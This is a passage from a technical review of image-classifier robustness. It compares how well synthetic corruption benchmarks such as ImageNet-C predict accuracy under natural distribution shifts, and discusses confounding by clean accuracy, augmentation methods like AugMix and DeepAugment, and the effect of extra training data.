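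They also found two corruptions that don't overlap with any in ImageNet-C. One paints a border of a single shade around the image, and the other covers a random square of it. Three of the four networks did worse than the ordinary ResNet-50 on both, although all four did better on ImageNet-C.

### A suite designed to predict natural robustness

The team's second study used the overlapping score to design a better suite. They clustered 40 candidate corruptions into six categories, grouping those with a high overlap. Researchers can test each trained network on all the other corruptions, so 40 corruptions require only 41 networks of a given architecture, even though they form 780 pairs.

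For each of 21 ImageNet models, the team then measured the accuracy drop on synthetic suites and on natural test sets. The table shows the team's correlations for ImageNet-C next to those that Taori and colleagues found using effective robustness and a broader average of corruptions. Their ObjectNet figure comes from their full appendix table.

| Natural test | Grenoble team, accuracy drop | Taori and colleagues, effective robustness |
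|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.857 | 0.24 |
| ObjectNet | 0.807 | 0.06 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.565 | 0.35 |

ImageNet-C's average correlation across all the natural tests in the Grenoble study was 0.702. This is lower than the average of the three figures above because it includes other tests with which ImageNet-C correlated less strongly.

The team identified three properties that affect how well a suite's scores track natural robustness: how many of the six categories it covers, how evenly it divides its corruptions among them, and how many corruptions it has. Covering more categories helps because a natural shift may involve changes that a suite of only noise and blur would miss. Balance keeps one category from dominating the average, as texture damage does in ImageNet-C. The more corruptions a suite has, the less its average depends on any one of them.

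The team used these properties to build a suite called ImageNet-Syn2Nat, which raised the average correlation from 0.702 to 0.748. The correlation rose for renditions but fell for ImageNetV2, and an average gain of 0.046 is small for a sample of 21 models. A test on models that weren't used to design the suite would be more convincing.

Even a well-balanced suite can hide differences if researchers report only its average. *CNS-Bench* (2025) ranks models by accuracy drop at seven strengths of ImageNet-C's contrast corruption, and the order differs between strengths. The ranking by overall average may therefore not hold at the strength a user cares about.

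### How clean accuracy raises both scores

A confounder affects two quantities and so makes them rise and fall together, even if neither affects the other. Clean accuracy is a confounder here because a better classifier tends to get more corrupted images and more new photographs right. An invented example with four models shows how this can mislead.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Accuracy under natural shift |
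|---|---|---|---|
| Standard A | 60% | 25% | 47% |
| Standard B | 70% | 35% | 58% |
| Standard C | 80% | 45% | 69% |
| Augmented | 75% | 60% | 63.5% |

For the three standard models, accuracy on corrupted images is exactly clean accuracy minus 35 points, and accuracy under the natural shift is exactly 1.1 times clean accuracy minus 19 points. A standard model with 75% clean accuracy should therefore get 40% of the corrupted images right and 63.5% of the naturally shifted ones.

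The augmented model scores 20 points above the first prediction and exactly matches the second. Its data augmentation made it far more robust to corruptions but gave it no effective robustness to the natural shift. Yet the correlation between the last two columns across the four models is about 0.77. Someone who saw only that correlation might conclude that the corruption suite was a good guide to natural robustness and that the augmentation was worth copying.

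The accuracy drop seems to solve this problem by subtracting clean accuracy. In this example it does help, lowering the correlation to 0.29, but only because the three standard models all lose the same 35 points under corruption. More generally, if accuracy under a shift follows the line $\mathrm{acc}_2 = b \times \mathrm{acc}_1 + k$, then

$$\text{accuracy drop} = \mathrm{acc}_1 - \mathrm{acc}_2 = (1-b)\,\mathrm{acc}_1 - k$$

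The drop is independent of clean accuracy only if the slope $b$ is 1. If the slope is above 1 for both the corruptions and the natural shift, more accurate models have smaller drops on both, so the two drops are correlated.

The measured slope of accuracy on shifted images against clean accuracy is often above 1. It is 1.11 for ImageNetV2 in Recht and colleagues' fit, and it can be much steeper for corruptions. In Taori and colleagues' list, EfficientNet-B0 scores 76.5% on clean images and averages 43.8% on corrupted ones, while the larger EfficientNet-B5 scores 83.1% and 60.3%, which gives a slope of about 2.5. The drop shrinks from 32.7 points to 22.8, although both are standard models with no robustness intervention.

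The invented example gives the same result with a steeper slope. If standard models B and C get 40% and 55% of the corrupted images right, instead of 35% and 45%, the correlation between the two accuracy drops is 0.71. The augmented model is still 12.5 points above the line for corruptions and still has no effective robustness to the natural shift.

### How much of the 0.857 clean accuracy could explain

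A rough calculation suggests that clean accuracy could explain much of the correlation on ImageNetV2, but probably not all of it. If the clean accuracies of a set of models are spread evenly between 62% and 84%, Recht and colleagues' line predicts ImageNetV2 drops of 13.4 to 11.0 points, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. In Taori and colleagues' data, the scatter around the line is about 0.4 points for standard models and 0.7 for the others. Clean accuracy would therefore account for half to three quarters of the variance in the drop.

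That alone would produce a substantial correlation with any other score that depends on clean accuracy. But clean accuracy could produce a correlation of 0.857 on its own only if it also determined the drop under corruption almost completely, and it doesn't. A ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix has almost the same clean accuracy as an ordinary one (75.8% and 76.1%), but loses 17.5 points under corruption instead of 34.5.

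Other differences between the studies must matter too. The Grenoble team had only 21 models, so the 95% confidence interval around 0.857 runs from about 0.68 to 0.94, even if the models are independent. The studies also used different models. Taori and colleagues excluded standard models from their correlation and included many adversarially trained ones. The choice of models can change the result a lot even when the score is calculated the same way, as it did on ImageNet-R when they looked at a single group. Calculating both scores for the same set of models would show how much of the gap comes from each cause.

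The pattern across the three natural tests fits the explanation based on clean accuracy. On ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, where clean accuracy predicts the results of standard models almost perfectly, the correlation is 0.6 and 0.7 lower, respectively, with effective robustness than with accuracy drops. On renditions, where extra data and some interventions make a large difference, it is only 0.2 lower.

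Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, also found that scores could agree closely while adding little information. They compared 39 models on ImageNet-C and several natural tests, and the models' ranks on all of them were highly correlated. To measure what each score added to clean ImageNet accuracy, they trained simple classifiers to guess which of 12 families a model belonged to. Most robustness scores barely improved the guesses. Scores from new photographs or video helped more than scores from altered ImageNet images, and the most useful pair was ObjectNet and the video frames of YTBB-Robust. Guessing a model's family tests a score's usefulness only indirectly, but it does show whether the score separates models that clean accuracy cannot.

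In a more direct analysis, Djolonga and colleagues removed the part of each score that a linear fit to ImageNet accuracy could predict. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of scores varies most, to the remainder. Only the first component explained more variation than expected by chance. So robustness scores share something besides clean accuracy, but apparently little more than a single factor. That factor could be extra training data, which many of the 39 models had and which can improve results on several tests at once.

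They found a similar effect when they compared robustness with transfer learning. A model's average robustness score correlated at 0.73 with its performance after being adapted to 19 other tasks. When they subtracted ImageNet accuracy from the robustness score, the correlation fell to 0.12.

### Colour corruptions and video frames

The highest correlations come from a study of video frames. In *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained 12 architectures to recognise 23 kinds of object in frames from YouTube videos. They trained each architecture once from scratch and once from a network pretrained on ImageNet, giving 24 models. They ran the models on each test frame and on the five frames before it and the five after it, a span of about two thirds of a second.

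A plain accuracy drop would be useless here, because neighbouring frames are about as hard to classify as the original. Gu and colleagues instead looked only at the frames that a model classified correctly, and measured how often it was also right about the neighbour. In symbols, if $d$ turns an image $x$ with the label $y$ into its neighbour, or into a corrupted copy, the score is

$$R_d(f) = P\big(f(d(x)) = y \mid f(x) = y\big)$$

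This score for video correlated strongly with the same score for synthetic changes in saturation (0.96), hue (0.95) and brightness (0.93). The correlation was much lower for Gaussian noise (0.65) and JPEG compression (0.40), and slightly negative for pixelation (−0.10). Gu and colleagues concluded that colour distortions were good proxies for natural changes between frames when no suitable video was available.

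Counting only the frames a model gets right reduces the influence of clean accuracy but does not remove it. A weaker model may get frames right by narrower margins, so smaller changes are enough to cause errors. In Gu and colleagues' data, more accurate models were more robust both to changes between frames and to changes in colour.

The 24 models also form two separate groups. Those trained from scratch had accuracies between 72.5% and 80.4%, and those pretrained on ImageNet had accuracies between 83.9% and 88.7%. If pretraining improves both colour robustness and video robustness, the gap between the groups can produce a high correlation even if the two kinds of robustness are only weakly correlated within each group.

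Taori and colleagues controlled for clean accuracy and found correlations of only about 0.1 to 0.5 between robustness to colour corruptions and robustness on video. The comparison is imperfect because they also used models trained on ImageNet instead of video frames, and test sets from which human reviewers had removed unsuitable clips.

The model trained on altered saturation is better evidence about whether colour robustness causes video robustness. It became very robust to saturation changes but hardly more robust across video frames. The training also made little difference on other tests. In Taori and colleagues' list, the model's average accuracy on corrupted images is 42.4%, compared with 42.1% for the same network with ordinary training, and its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 is −0.27 points, compared with −0.36.

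This result is compatible with the high correlations in the earlier study. To keep the comparison fair, Gu and colleagues had left colour distortions out of the training of all 24 models. Those models could become robust to colour changes only as a side effect of some other improvement, such as better features from ImageNet, which could also help with video. A model trained directly on one colour change can get the high score without that other improvement. So a corruption can be a good indicator among models not trained on it, but stop being one once developers train on it.

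### When raw accuracy is the right score

Someone choosing a classifier may not care whether a model gets more of the new photographs right because it is especially robust or because it is a better classifier overall. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) treats effective robustness and absolute accuracy under a shift as separate goals, since a model can be much more accurate under the shift than its in-distribution accuracy predicts and still get fewer images right than other models.

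The same concern applies to changes in training. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023), which covers models that learn from few labelled images, reports that interventions often fail to improve both effective and relative robustness.

A correlation between raw scores can be useful as it stands for choosing among existing models. For example, *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.759 between mean performance on synthetic and real corruptions of driving scenes. Using correlations between accuracy drops cannot be justified in this way, because a model with a small drop may still get many images wrong.

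Even raw accuracy on corrupted images may predict performance on natural shifts less well than clean accuracy, which developers usually know already. A reviewer of Taori and colleagues' paper called clean accuracy "by far the best indicator" of that performance. Accuracy on corrupted images can even rank two models in the wrong order. The ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix classifies 58.3% of corrupted images correctly and EfficientNet-B4 classifies 57.2%, but EfficientNet-B4 has higher clean accuracy (82.2% against 75.8%). Combining Recht and colleagues' line with the two models' effective robustness suggests that EfficientNet-B4 is also six or seven points more accurate on ImageNetV2.

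Clean accuracy is a less reliable guide when models have trained on different data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) points out that the original definition of effective robustness relies on a single clean test set. The paper fits separate lines for models trained on ImageNet and models trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of 15 million Flickr images. ImageNet's test images are themselves a shift from the YFCC-15M models' training data, so effective robustness measured against ImageNet accuracy can partly reflect which images a model trained on. ImageNet-C has the same problem because it consists of altered ImageNet images.

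## Experiments that change the training of a fixed network

A controlled experiment trains the same network design with and without an intervention, then tests both versions on synthetic corruptions and natural shifts. This removes the other differences that exist between public models. Hendrycks and colleagues ran the best-known experiments of this kind in the paper that introduced ImageNet-R. They found that some kinds of data augmentation improve accuracy on both corrupted images and renditions, but barely improve it on other natural shifts.

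### How the augmentations alter an image

Hendrycks and colleagues tested three elaborate augmentation methods that change an image's appearance but keep its label. AugMix and DeepAugment don't use any of ImageNet-C's corruptions, as the benchmark's rules require.

**AugMix** blends several lightly altered copies of a training image:

1. Make three copies of the image.
2. Apply a short random chain of simple operations to each copy, such as shifting it, rotating it or reducing its number of brightness levels.
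3. Average the three copies with random weights.
4. Blend that average with the original image, again in a random proportion.

If $c_i$ is the chain of operations for copy $i$, the weights $w_i$ add up to 1, and $m$ is a random number between 0 and 1, the new image is

$$x_{\text{mix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,c_i(x)$$

The blending gives a lot of variety without making the object unrecognisable, as a long chain of operations easily could. AugMix also adds a term to the training objective that penalises differences among the network's predictions for the original image and two different blends of it.

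**Style transfer**, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced for this purpose in 2019, uses a second network to repaint each photograph in the style of an artwork. The result keeps the object's outline but has brush strokes where there was fur or bark, so the classifier can't identify the object by its texture. Developers normally mix these images with ordinary photographs, because training on repainted images alone lowers accuracy on ordinary ones. A ResNet-50 trained only on repainted images in Taori and colleagues' collection has a clean accuracy of only 60.2%.

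**DeepAugment** is Hendrycks and colleagues' own method. It makes new images by passing old ones through a damaged network:

1. Take a network that turns one image into another. Hendrycks and colleagues used an autoencoder, which compresses an image and reconstructs it, and a super-resolution network, which adds detail to a small image.
2. Damage the network's weights at random, for example by setting some to zero or reversing their signs.
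3. Pass a training image through it, distorting the signals between layers as well.
4. Save the output as a new training image with the old label.

The damage affects images differently, and the results vary far more than rotated or sheared copies do. Hendrycks and colleagues used these two networks to generate a fixed set of images, then trained the classifier on it as usual.

The network that alters the images doesn't need to be trained. A variant called Noise2Net alters them during training with small networks whose random weights change with every batch. A ResNet-50 trained this way misclassifies 57.6% of renditions, compared with 57.8% for standard DeepAugment. The benefit therefore seems to come from the variety of distortions rather than from anything the autoencoder or super-resolution network has learned about images.

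### One network on four tests

The table gives Hendrycks and colleagues' main results. Every row is for a ResNet-50 except the last, which is for a deeper ResNet. The mCE column gives the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C. Lower is better in every column except the last.

| Network | Clean error | ImageNet-C mCE | ImageNet-R error | ImageNet-A accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 63.9% | 2.2% |
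| + speckle noise | 24.2% | 68.3 | 62.1% | not given |
| + style transfer | 25.4% | 69.3 | 58.5% | 2.0% |
| + AugMix | 22.5% | 65.3 | 58.9% | 3.8% |
| + DeepAugment | 23.3% | 60.4 | 57.8% | 3.5% |
| + DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2% | 53.6 | 53.2% | 3.9% |
| + self-attention (CBAM) | 22.4% | 70.0 | 63.2% | 6.9% |
| + adversarial training | 46.2% | 94.0 | 68.6% | 1.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 21.7% | 69.3 | 58.7% | 6.1% |

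Combining DeepAugment and AugMix lowered the mCE by 23.1 points and the error on renditions by 10.7 points. Clean error rose slightly, so higher clean accuracy can't explain the gain on renditions. That gain is good evidence that altering training images with software can help with a natural shift.

The result also held for a larger network, ResNeXt-101. The same combination cut its mCE from 66.7 to 44.5 and its rendition error from 57.5% to 47.9%, but its accuracy on ImageNet-A rose only from 10.2% to 11.5%.

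Across the nine networks in the table, mCE and rendition error have a correlation (r) of about 0.93, or 0.88 without the adversarially trained network. ImageNet-C would therefore have been a fairly good guide for a developer choosing among these interventions to reduce rendition error. It would not have helped predict ImageNet-A accuracy, whose correlation with mCE is close to zero without the adversarially trained network.

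Even for renditions, mCE is only a rough guide. Speckle noise, style transfer, self-attention and the deeper network all gave an mCE between 68 and 70, but their rendition errors range from 58.5% to 63.2%. Part of the reason is that mCE is an average, so methods can reach similar scores by improving on different corruptions. Nearly three quarters of the mCE gain from speckle noise, which multiplies each pixel by a random factor, comes from ImageNet-C's three noise corruptions. This can't fully explain the range, since self-attention spread its gains more widely across corruptions and helped even less with renditions.

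DeepAugment's two networks also rank differently on corruptions and renditions. Used alone, the super-resolution network gave a lower mCE on ImageNet-C (64.0, against 67.0 for the autoencoder), but the autoencoder gave a lower error on renditions (58.5%, against 60.3%).

Small differences between rows may not come from the interventions. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50 with a different codebase, its mCE was 80.6 instead of 76.7. The gains from DeepAugment and AugMix are much too large to be explained by a change of codebase, but smaller gaps, such as the one between style transfer and self-attention, could be.

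The tiny gains on ImageNet-A are hard to interpret because its images are ones that a ResNet-50 got wrong, so any similar network starts with accuracy near zero. But ResNet-50 had almost the same clean error with AugMix as with self-attention, and its ImageNet-A accuracy was 3.8% with AugMix and 6.9% with self-attention. ImageNet-A can therefore distinguish between interventions even when accuracy is this low, and the interventions that do best on it differ from those that do best on the corruption suite.

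### Larger networks, attention modules and adversarial training

ResNet-152 has about 60 million weights, compared with 25.5 million for ResNet-50, and it did better on all four tests. Hendrycks and colleagues count this as evidence that larger models are more robust. It hardly counts as evidence under the effective-robustness measure, because larger networks with ordinary training are among the standard models that define the expected accuracy. Their higher accuracy under a shift roughly reflects their higher accuracy overall. This distinction may not matter to someone who only wants more correct answers.

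Hendrycks and colleagues tested two self-attention modules, CBAM and squeeze-and-excitation, which are small additions that let a convolutional network use information from distant parts of an image. In ResNet-50, CBAM lowered the mCE on ImageNet-C to 70.0 and squeeze-and-excitation lowered it to 68.2, about as much as style transfer did. But adding squeeze-and-excitation to three larger networks raised the error on renditions by 0.3 to 1.6 points, even though it lowered the error on ordinary photographs of the same classes.

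Adversarial training nearly doubled ResNet-50's clean error and beat ordinary training on only two corruptions in the table, frosted glass and pixelation, which both destroy fine detail. The version that Hendrycks and colleagues tested trains on images in which each pixel can change by up to 4 of its 255 brightness levels, in whatever way causes the most errors. On fog, contrast and brightness, the network did worse than AlexNet, with corruption errors of 118, 111 and 104. Adversarial training probably teaches a network to ignore small local changes and depend on larger patterns, which fog and low contrast weaken.

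Adversarial training can help with renditions despite the poor result for ResNet-50, but the outcome depends on the recipe and the network. One adversarially trained model in Taori and colleagues' collection, which has extra blocks that smooth the network's internal signals, was 5.7 points more accurate on renditions than its ordinary counterpart. It also had the highest effective robustness of any model without extra data. AdvProp, which trains on clean and adversarial images with separate internal normalisation for each, produced the most accurate model on renditions among those without extra data, at 57.8%. That model was an EfficientNet, which was more accurate than a ResNet-50 to begin with.

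### Storefronts in France and photographs of clothing

Renditions look very different from ordinary photographs. To test smaller changes, Hendrycks and colleagues built two more datasets, each with its own training set, and changed one attribute at a time.

StreetView StoreFronts contains pictures of shop fronts from Google's street-level photographs, and the network classifies each one as one of 20 types of business, such as bakery or car wash. The training set has 200,000 images from the United States, Canada and Mexico, all taken in 2019 with a newer camera system. One test set comes from the same source. The others differ in the camera (an older one), the year (2017 or 2018) or the location (France).

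The camera and the year made little difference, adding at most 1.4 points to ResNet-50's error of 27.2%. France doubled the error to 56.7%. None of the augmentations helped much:

| Network | Error, same source | Error, France | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 27.2% | 56.7% | 29.5 points |
| + speckle noise | 28.5% | 57.4% | 28.9 points |
| + style transfer | 29.9% | 59.3% | 29.4 points |
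| + DeepAugment | 30.5% | 59.1% | 28.6 points |
| + AugMix | 26.6% | 55.4% | 28.8 points |

DeepAugment, the best single method on both ImageNet-C and renditions, made results on the French storefronts worse by 2.4 points. AugMix improved them by 1.3 points, but about half of that gain also appeared on the original kind of storefront. Google's storefront images are not public, so other researchers can't repeat the test.

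DeepFashion Remixed tests how well a network names the items of clothing in a photograph. The 48,000 training images all show a medium-sized subject with a medium amount of the garment hidden, from one type of viewpoint and with no zoom. Eight test sets each change one of these attributes. Because a photograph can show several garments, the score is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the network ranks the right labels above the wrong ones.

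ResNet-50 scored 77.6 on images like its training images and averaged 55.1 on the eight shifted sets. AugMix raised these scores to 80.4 and 57.3, and DeepAugment to 79.7 and 56.3. A ResNet-152 scored 80.0 and 57.1. All three scored higher than the original ResNet-50 on both measures, but none narrowed the gap between them.

Random erasure deletes rectangles from the training images, which imitates a partly hidden garment. It raised the score on heavily hidden garments from 41.2 to 42.6, while style transfer, which does not imitate hidden garments, raised it to 43.2. In this experiment, matching an augmentation to the expected shift was no better than generally useful training.

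Hendrycks and colleagues use texture to explain why augmentations helped on some tests but not others. Convolutional networks rely heavily on texture to recognise objects, and both corruptions and renditions change it. An augmentation that disrupts texture forces the network to use other cues, so it helps on both tests. It helps little with a French bakery, which has ordinary textures but an unfamiliar design, or with a coat seen from another angle, which is still made of the same cloth. This explanation fits most of their results, although they did not measure how much each network relied on texture. They also raise the alternative that existing augmentations are too narrow to cover changes like a different style of building.

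### A dispute about what the results mean

Hendrycks and colleagues were partly answering an earlier draft by Taori and colleagues from late 2019, titled *When Robustness Doesn't Promote Robustness*. The draft had results for only two natural test sets, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Vid-Robust. Hendrycks and colleagues read it as claiming that synthetic interventions, including varied data augmentation, do not help with natural shifts. One counterexample is enough to refute such a broad claim, and they had a second because the same augmentations also reduced errors on a small set of photographs with real blur. They concluded that ImageNet-C is "a controlled and systematic proxy for real-world robustness".

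Taori and colleagues responded by adding ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment models to their own collection. For the networks trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix, they measured the following effective robustness:

| Network | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 14.2 points | 10.2 points | −0.1 points |
| ResNeXt-101 | 13.2 points | 11.2 points | 0.3 points |

They found no effective robustness on ObjectNet either.

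These figures agree with Hendrycks and colleagues' results where the two overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the ResNet-50 became 10.7 points more accurate on renditions, and Taori and colleagues found that the same network was 10.2 points more accurate than expected for a standard model. The measures differ, but their values should be similar because clean accuracy barely changed.

This training raised the ResNet-50's score on renditions by more than ten points, but the gain on ImageNetV2's new Flickr photographs was no larger than the differences between ordinary ResNet-50s. The texture explanation would predict this too, since photographs of ordinary objects have the textures that a network learned in training.

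The teams disagreed mainly about how far to generalise. Hendrycks and colleagues did not report results for ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet, and the 2019 draft did not include renditions. In the summer of 2020, a reviewer of Taori and colleagues' paper pointed out that some interventions do work on ImageNet-R, asked for a more careful account of what counts as a natural shift, and suggested describing the paper's test sets as shifts among ImageNet-like images. Sketches, renditions, night scenes and bad weather would then be separate cases. The reviewer later thanked the team for adding ImageNet-R "even though it doesn't make the story easier".

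In July 2020, Taori and colleagues posted an abstract that reported "little to no transfer of robustness" from synthetic to natural shifts, based on tests of 196 models under 211 conditions. In the September version, they added "often" before that phrase, which makes the claim compatible with a large gain on renditions.

Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that ImageNet-C is a proxy for real-world robustness is harder to defend. It fits their results on renditions and blur but not those on storefronts and clothing, and they write in the abstract that no method consistently improved robustness. They conclude more carefully that robustness has several separate components, so no single score can measure all of it. Taori and colleagues' results support that conclusion better than they support the title of their first draft.

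### Video frames and training on single corruptions

Adversarial training looks much better on video, at least by a measure that requires a network to classify every frame in a run of similar frames correctly. By this measure, Taori and colleagues found that adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 4.3 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 3.9 points on YTBB-Robust. These models are trained to give the same answer when an image changes slightly, and neighbouring frames differ only slightly.

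The adversarially trained networks mostly had negative relative robustness. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, the ordinary networks classified more frames correctly, and on YTBB-Robust, only some of the adversarially trained networks did better than the ordinary ones. This is because adversarial training lowered clean accuracy, to 58% and 62% for two of the ResNet-50s.

Taori and colleagues also trained ResNet-50s directly on ImageNet-C corruptions, one or a few at a time. Several of these did better than the ordinary network on YTBB-Robust's single anchor frames:

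| Training images altered by | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 5.4 points | 6.3 points |
| Gaussian noise, contrast, motion blur and JPEG compression | 4.8 points | 5.0 points |
| Gaussian noise | 3.6 points | 4.0 points |
| Pixelation | 5.4 points | 2.0 points |
| Removal of colour | 6.9 points | 1.8 points |

These gains did not carry over consistently to the other natural test sets, including ImageNet-Vid-Robust, the other set of video frames. Chance could account for the smaller gains. When two networks disagree on about a fifth of the 2,530 anchor frames, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about 0.9 points, and Taori and colleagues picked out the best results from a larger group. The gain from JPEG compression is too large to be explained by chance. YouTube clips are compressed, so a network that copes with compression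 damage might well have an advantage, but that would not explain why the advantage is missing from ImageNet-Vid-Robust.

Training with DeepAugment gave effective robustness on the anchor frames similar to that from training on several corruptions at once. DeepAugment therefore has some benefit on at least two natural shifts, renditions and video frames.

Testing on synthetic corruptions would have been a poor way to find some of the networks that improved on natural shifts. The network trained on greyscale images classified an average of 28.3% of corrupted images correctly, compared with 42.1% for the same network with ordinary training, yet it was slightly more accurate on YTBB-Robust. Training on a single corruption can also greatly reduce accuracy on clean images, which was only 31.9% for the network trained on defocus blur.

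### Attention transfer and the length of training

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks designed before 2020. In 2025, Hesse and colleagues compared matched groups of models that other people had trained, including many transformers, and there too adversarial training moved corruption and domain scores in opposite directions. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, August 2026) instead reports a controlled experiment with a small vision transformer and a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

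A vision transformer uses attention maps, which determine how much each patch of an image draws on every other patch. Ponnock first trained a "teacher" network to fill in hidden parts of images, without using labels. New networks then learned to classify the images in one of three ways:

- Training from scratch: the network starts from random weights.
- Fine-tuning: the network starts from the teacher's weights.
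- Attention transfer: the network starts from random weights and learns to copy the teacher's attention maps while it learns the labels.

All three use the same 100-class dataset, so extra data can't explain the differences. Ponnock trained three networks per method with different random seeds, and scored each by the share of its clean accuracy that it keeps, averaged over ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNetV2. (Ponnock calls this share effective robustness, but it does not compare a model with standard models of the same accuracy.)

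| Method | Share kept, natural shifts | ImageNet-C score |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.491 to 0.496 | 0.755 (one seed) |
| Attention transfer, full training | 0.485 to 0.490 | 0.707 to 0.712 |
| Training from scratch | 0.417 to 0.420 | 0.722 (one seed) |

On natural shifts, attention transfer does much better than training from scratch and almost as well as fine-tuning, but on ImageNet-C it does worst of the three. Someone who used ImageNet-C to decide whether to copy the teacher's attention would have decided against it and lost about seven points on the natural tests.

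The reversal on ImageNet-C is only 1.0 to 1.5 points, and only one network was trained from scratch, so another seed might remove it. Ponnock also notes that the corruptions may interact differently with the training augmentations in each condition. Clean accuracy doesn't explain the reversal, because the attention-transfer networks were about three points more accurate on clean images than the network trained from scratch, which should have helped them on both kinds of shift.

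The experiment also showed that stopping training when clean accuracy levels off can distort controlled comparisons of robustness. Ponnock at first stopped each network at that point, which for attention transfer came after 145 to 290 passes through the data. The three attention-transfer networks then trailed fine-tuning on natural shifts by 5.8, 3.2 and 1.8 points. When Ponnock trained them for the full 300 passes, the gaps shrank to 0.4, 0.1 and 1.1 points. The network that had stopped earliest also rose from 0.645 to 0.707 on ImageNet-C.

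The robustness of these networks was still improving after their clean accuracy had nearly stopped rising, so an intervention can look harmful just because training ended too soon. Earlier comparisons may have this problem too. For instance, Hendrycks and colleagues took their adversarially trained network from another team, so its training may differ from that of the ordinary ResNet-50 in more than the use of adversarial images.

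Ponnock also added a penalty that makes different patches attend to different parts of the image. At its strongest, the penalty changed how much attention varies between patches by half the gap between attention transfer and fine-tuning. The average effect on natural robustness stayed below one point at every strength, but with three seeds per strength, the experiment could have missed an effect of a few points.

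### Which interventions help on which shifts

For a developer with only the usual ImageNet training images, the choice of intervention depends on the expected shift. In the table, an intervention is helpful if it made the network more accurate on the shifted images. The storefront and clothing networks were trained on their own datasets with the same interventions.

| Natural shift | Helped | Did little or made things worse |
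|---|---|---|
| Renditions (ImageNet-R) | DeepAugment, AugMix, style transfer, larger networks, some adversarial training of large networks | Self-attention, speckle noise, adversarial training of ResNet-50 |
| Photographs that fooled ResNet-50 (ImageNet-A) | Larger networks, self-attention | DeepAugment, AugMix, style transfer, adversarial training |
| New photographs (ImageNetV2, ObjectNet) | Larger networks, roughly in line with their clean accuracy | DeepAugment with AugMix |
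| YouTube frames (YTBB-Robust) | Training on JPEG compression or Gaussian noise | Most adversarial training |
| Storefronts in France | AugMix, by 1.3 points | DeepAugment, style transfer, speckle noise |
| Clothing at new sizes and angles | AugMix, style transfer and larger networks, by about 2 points | Self-attention |

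## Experiments and comparisons that change the training data

DeepAugment and similar methods alter the images a network already trains on. Researchers can also train it on different images, and in 2020 Taori and colleagues found that this was the only intervention that helped on several natural shifts. The gains varied widely, and some models trained on far more data did not improve. These gains are also harder to interpret than gains from augmentation. A model trained on a billion web images may do well on sketches or blurry photographs simply because it trained on many of them.

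### Which extra data helped

The table shows five of the models trained on extra data in Taori and colleagues' collection. The last column gives each model's effective robustness on ImageNetV2, which is its accuracy there minus that of standard models with the same clean accuracy.

| Network | Extra training data | Clean accuracy | Average on corrupted images | Effective robustness, ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
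| ResNet-152 | ImageNet, 11,000 classes | 76.2% | 47.3% | 2.09 points |
| ResNeXt-101 | About a billion Instagram images | 84.2% | 63.2% | 1.51 points |
| EfficientNet-L2 NoisyStudent | Google's 300 million images | 88.3% | not given | 1.11 points |
| ResNet-101 | Google's 300 million images | 79.2% | 53.5% | −0.23 points |
| BiT ResNet-101, extra wide | ImageNet, all classes | 84.8% | 63.4% | −1.35 points |

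The number of training images predicts the gain poorly. Two networks trained on Google's collection are on opposite sides of the line for standard models, and so are two trained on larger versions of ImageNet. All five BiT networks are below the line. Training methods may explain some of these differences. NoisyStudent, for example, uses self-training, in which a network learns from labels that an earlier network assigned.

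Facebook researchers trained two versions of five other networks by related methods, which allows a closer comparison. One version used about 100 million Flickr images from the YFCC-100M collection, and the other used about a billion Instagram images. The Instagram version has higher effective robustness on ImageNetV2 for all five networks, by 0.5 to 0.9 points. For ResNet-50, it scores 1.35, compared with 0.52 for the Flickr version. The source or size of the data therefore seems to matter, although the Instagram versions also had the advantage of learning from hashtags.

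Even the successful models remained far from closing the gap. EfficientNet-L2 lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, where a standard model of the same accuracy would have lost about 8.6. Its effective robustness was higher on sequences of video frames, at 2.4 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 7.4 on YTBB-Robust. On renditions, some models trained on extra data gained nothing or did slightly worse than expected, including several trained on YFCC-100M or the full ImageNet.

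Testing only on synthetic corruptions could easily have hidden the advantage of training on Instagram images. One ResNeXt-101 trained this way classifies 82.7% of clean images and 60.8% of corrupted images correctly. PNASNet, a standard model, has the same clean accuracy and 61.8% accuracy on corrupted images. On ImageNetV2, however, the Instagram model's effective robustness is 1.59 points, compared with 0.21 for PNASNet. The same ResNeXt-101 without Instagram training classifies only 49.7% of corrupted images correctly, so the extra data improved accuracy on corrupted images, but by no more than the higher clean accuracy would predict.

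### Fewer images, fewer classes and a second source

To test whether the amount of training data affects robustness, Taori and colleagues trained networks on random fractions of ImageNet, from a half down to a thirty-second, the smallest having about 40 images per class. They also trained networks on 500, 250 and 125 of the classes and compared all of them on the 125 classes they shared. Accuracy fell with the amount of data, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not change.

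These experiments only cover datasets smaller than ImageNet, and Taori and colleagues suggest that size might start to matter once a model's clean accuracy is close to its limit. Size may also have made little difference because a random fraction of ImageNet has roughly the same variety of cameras, settings and styles as the whole.

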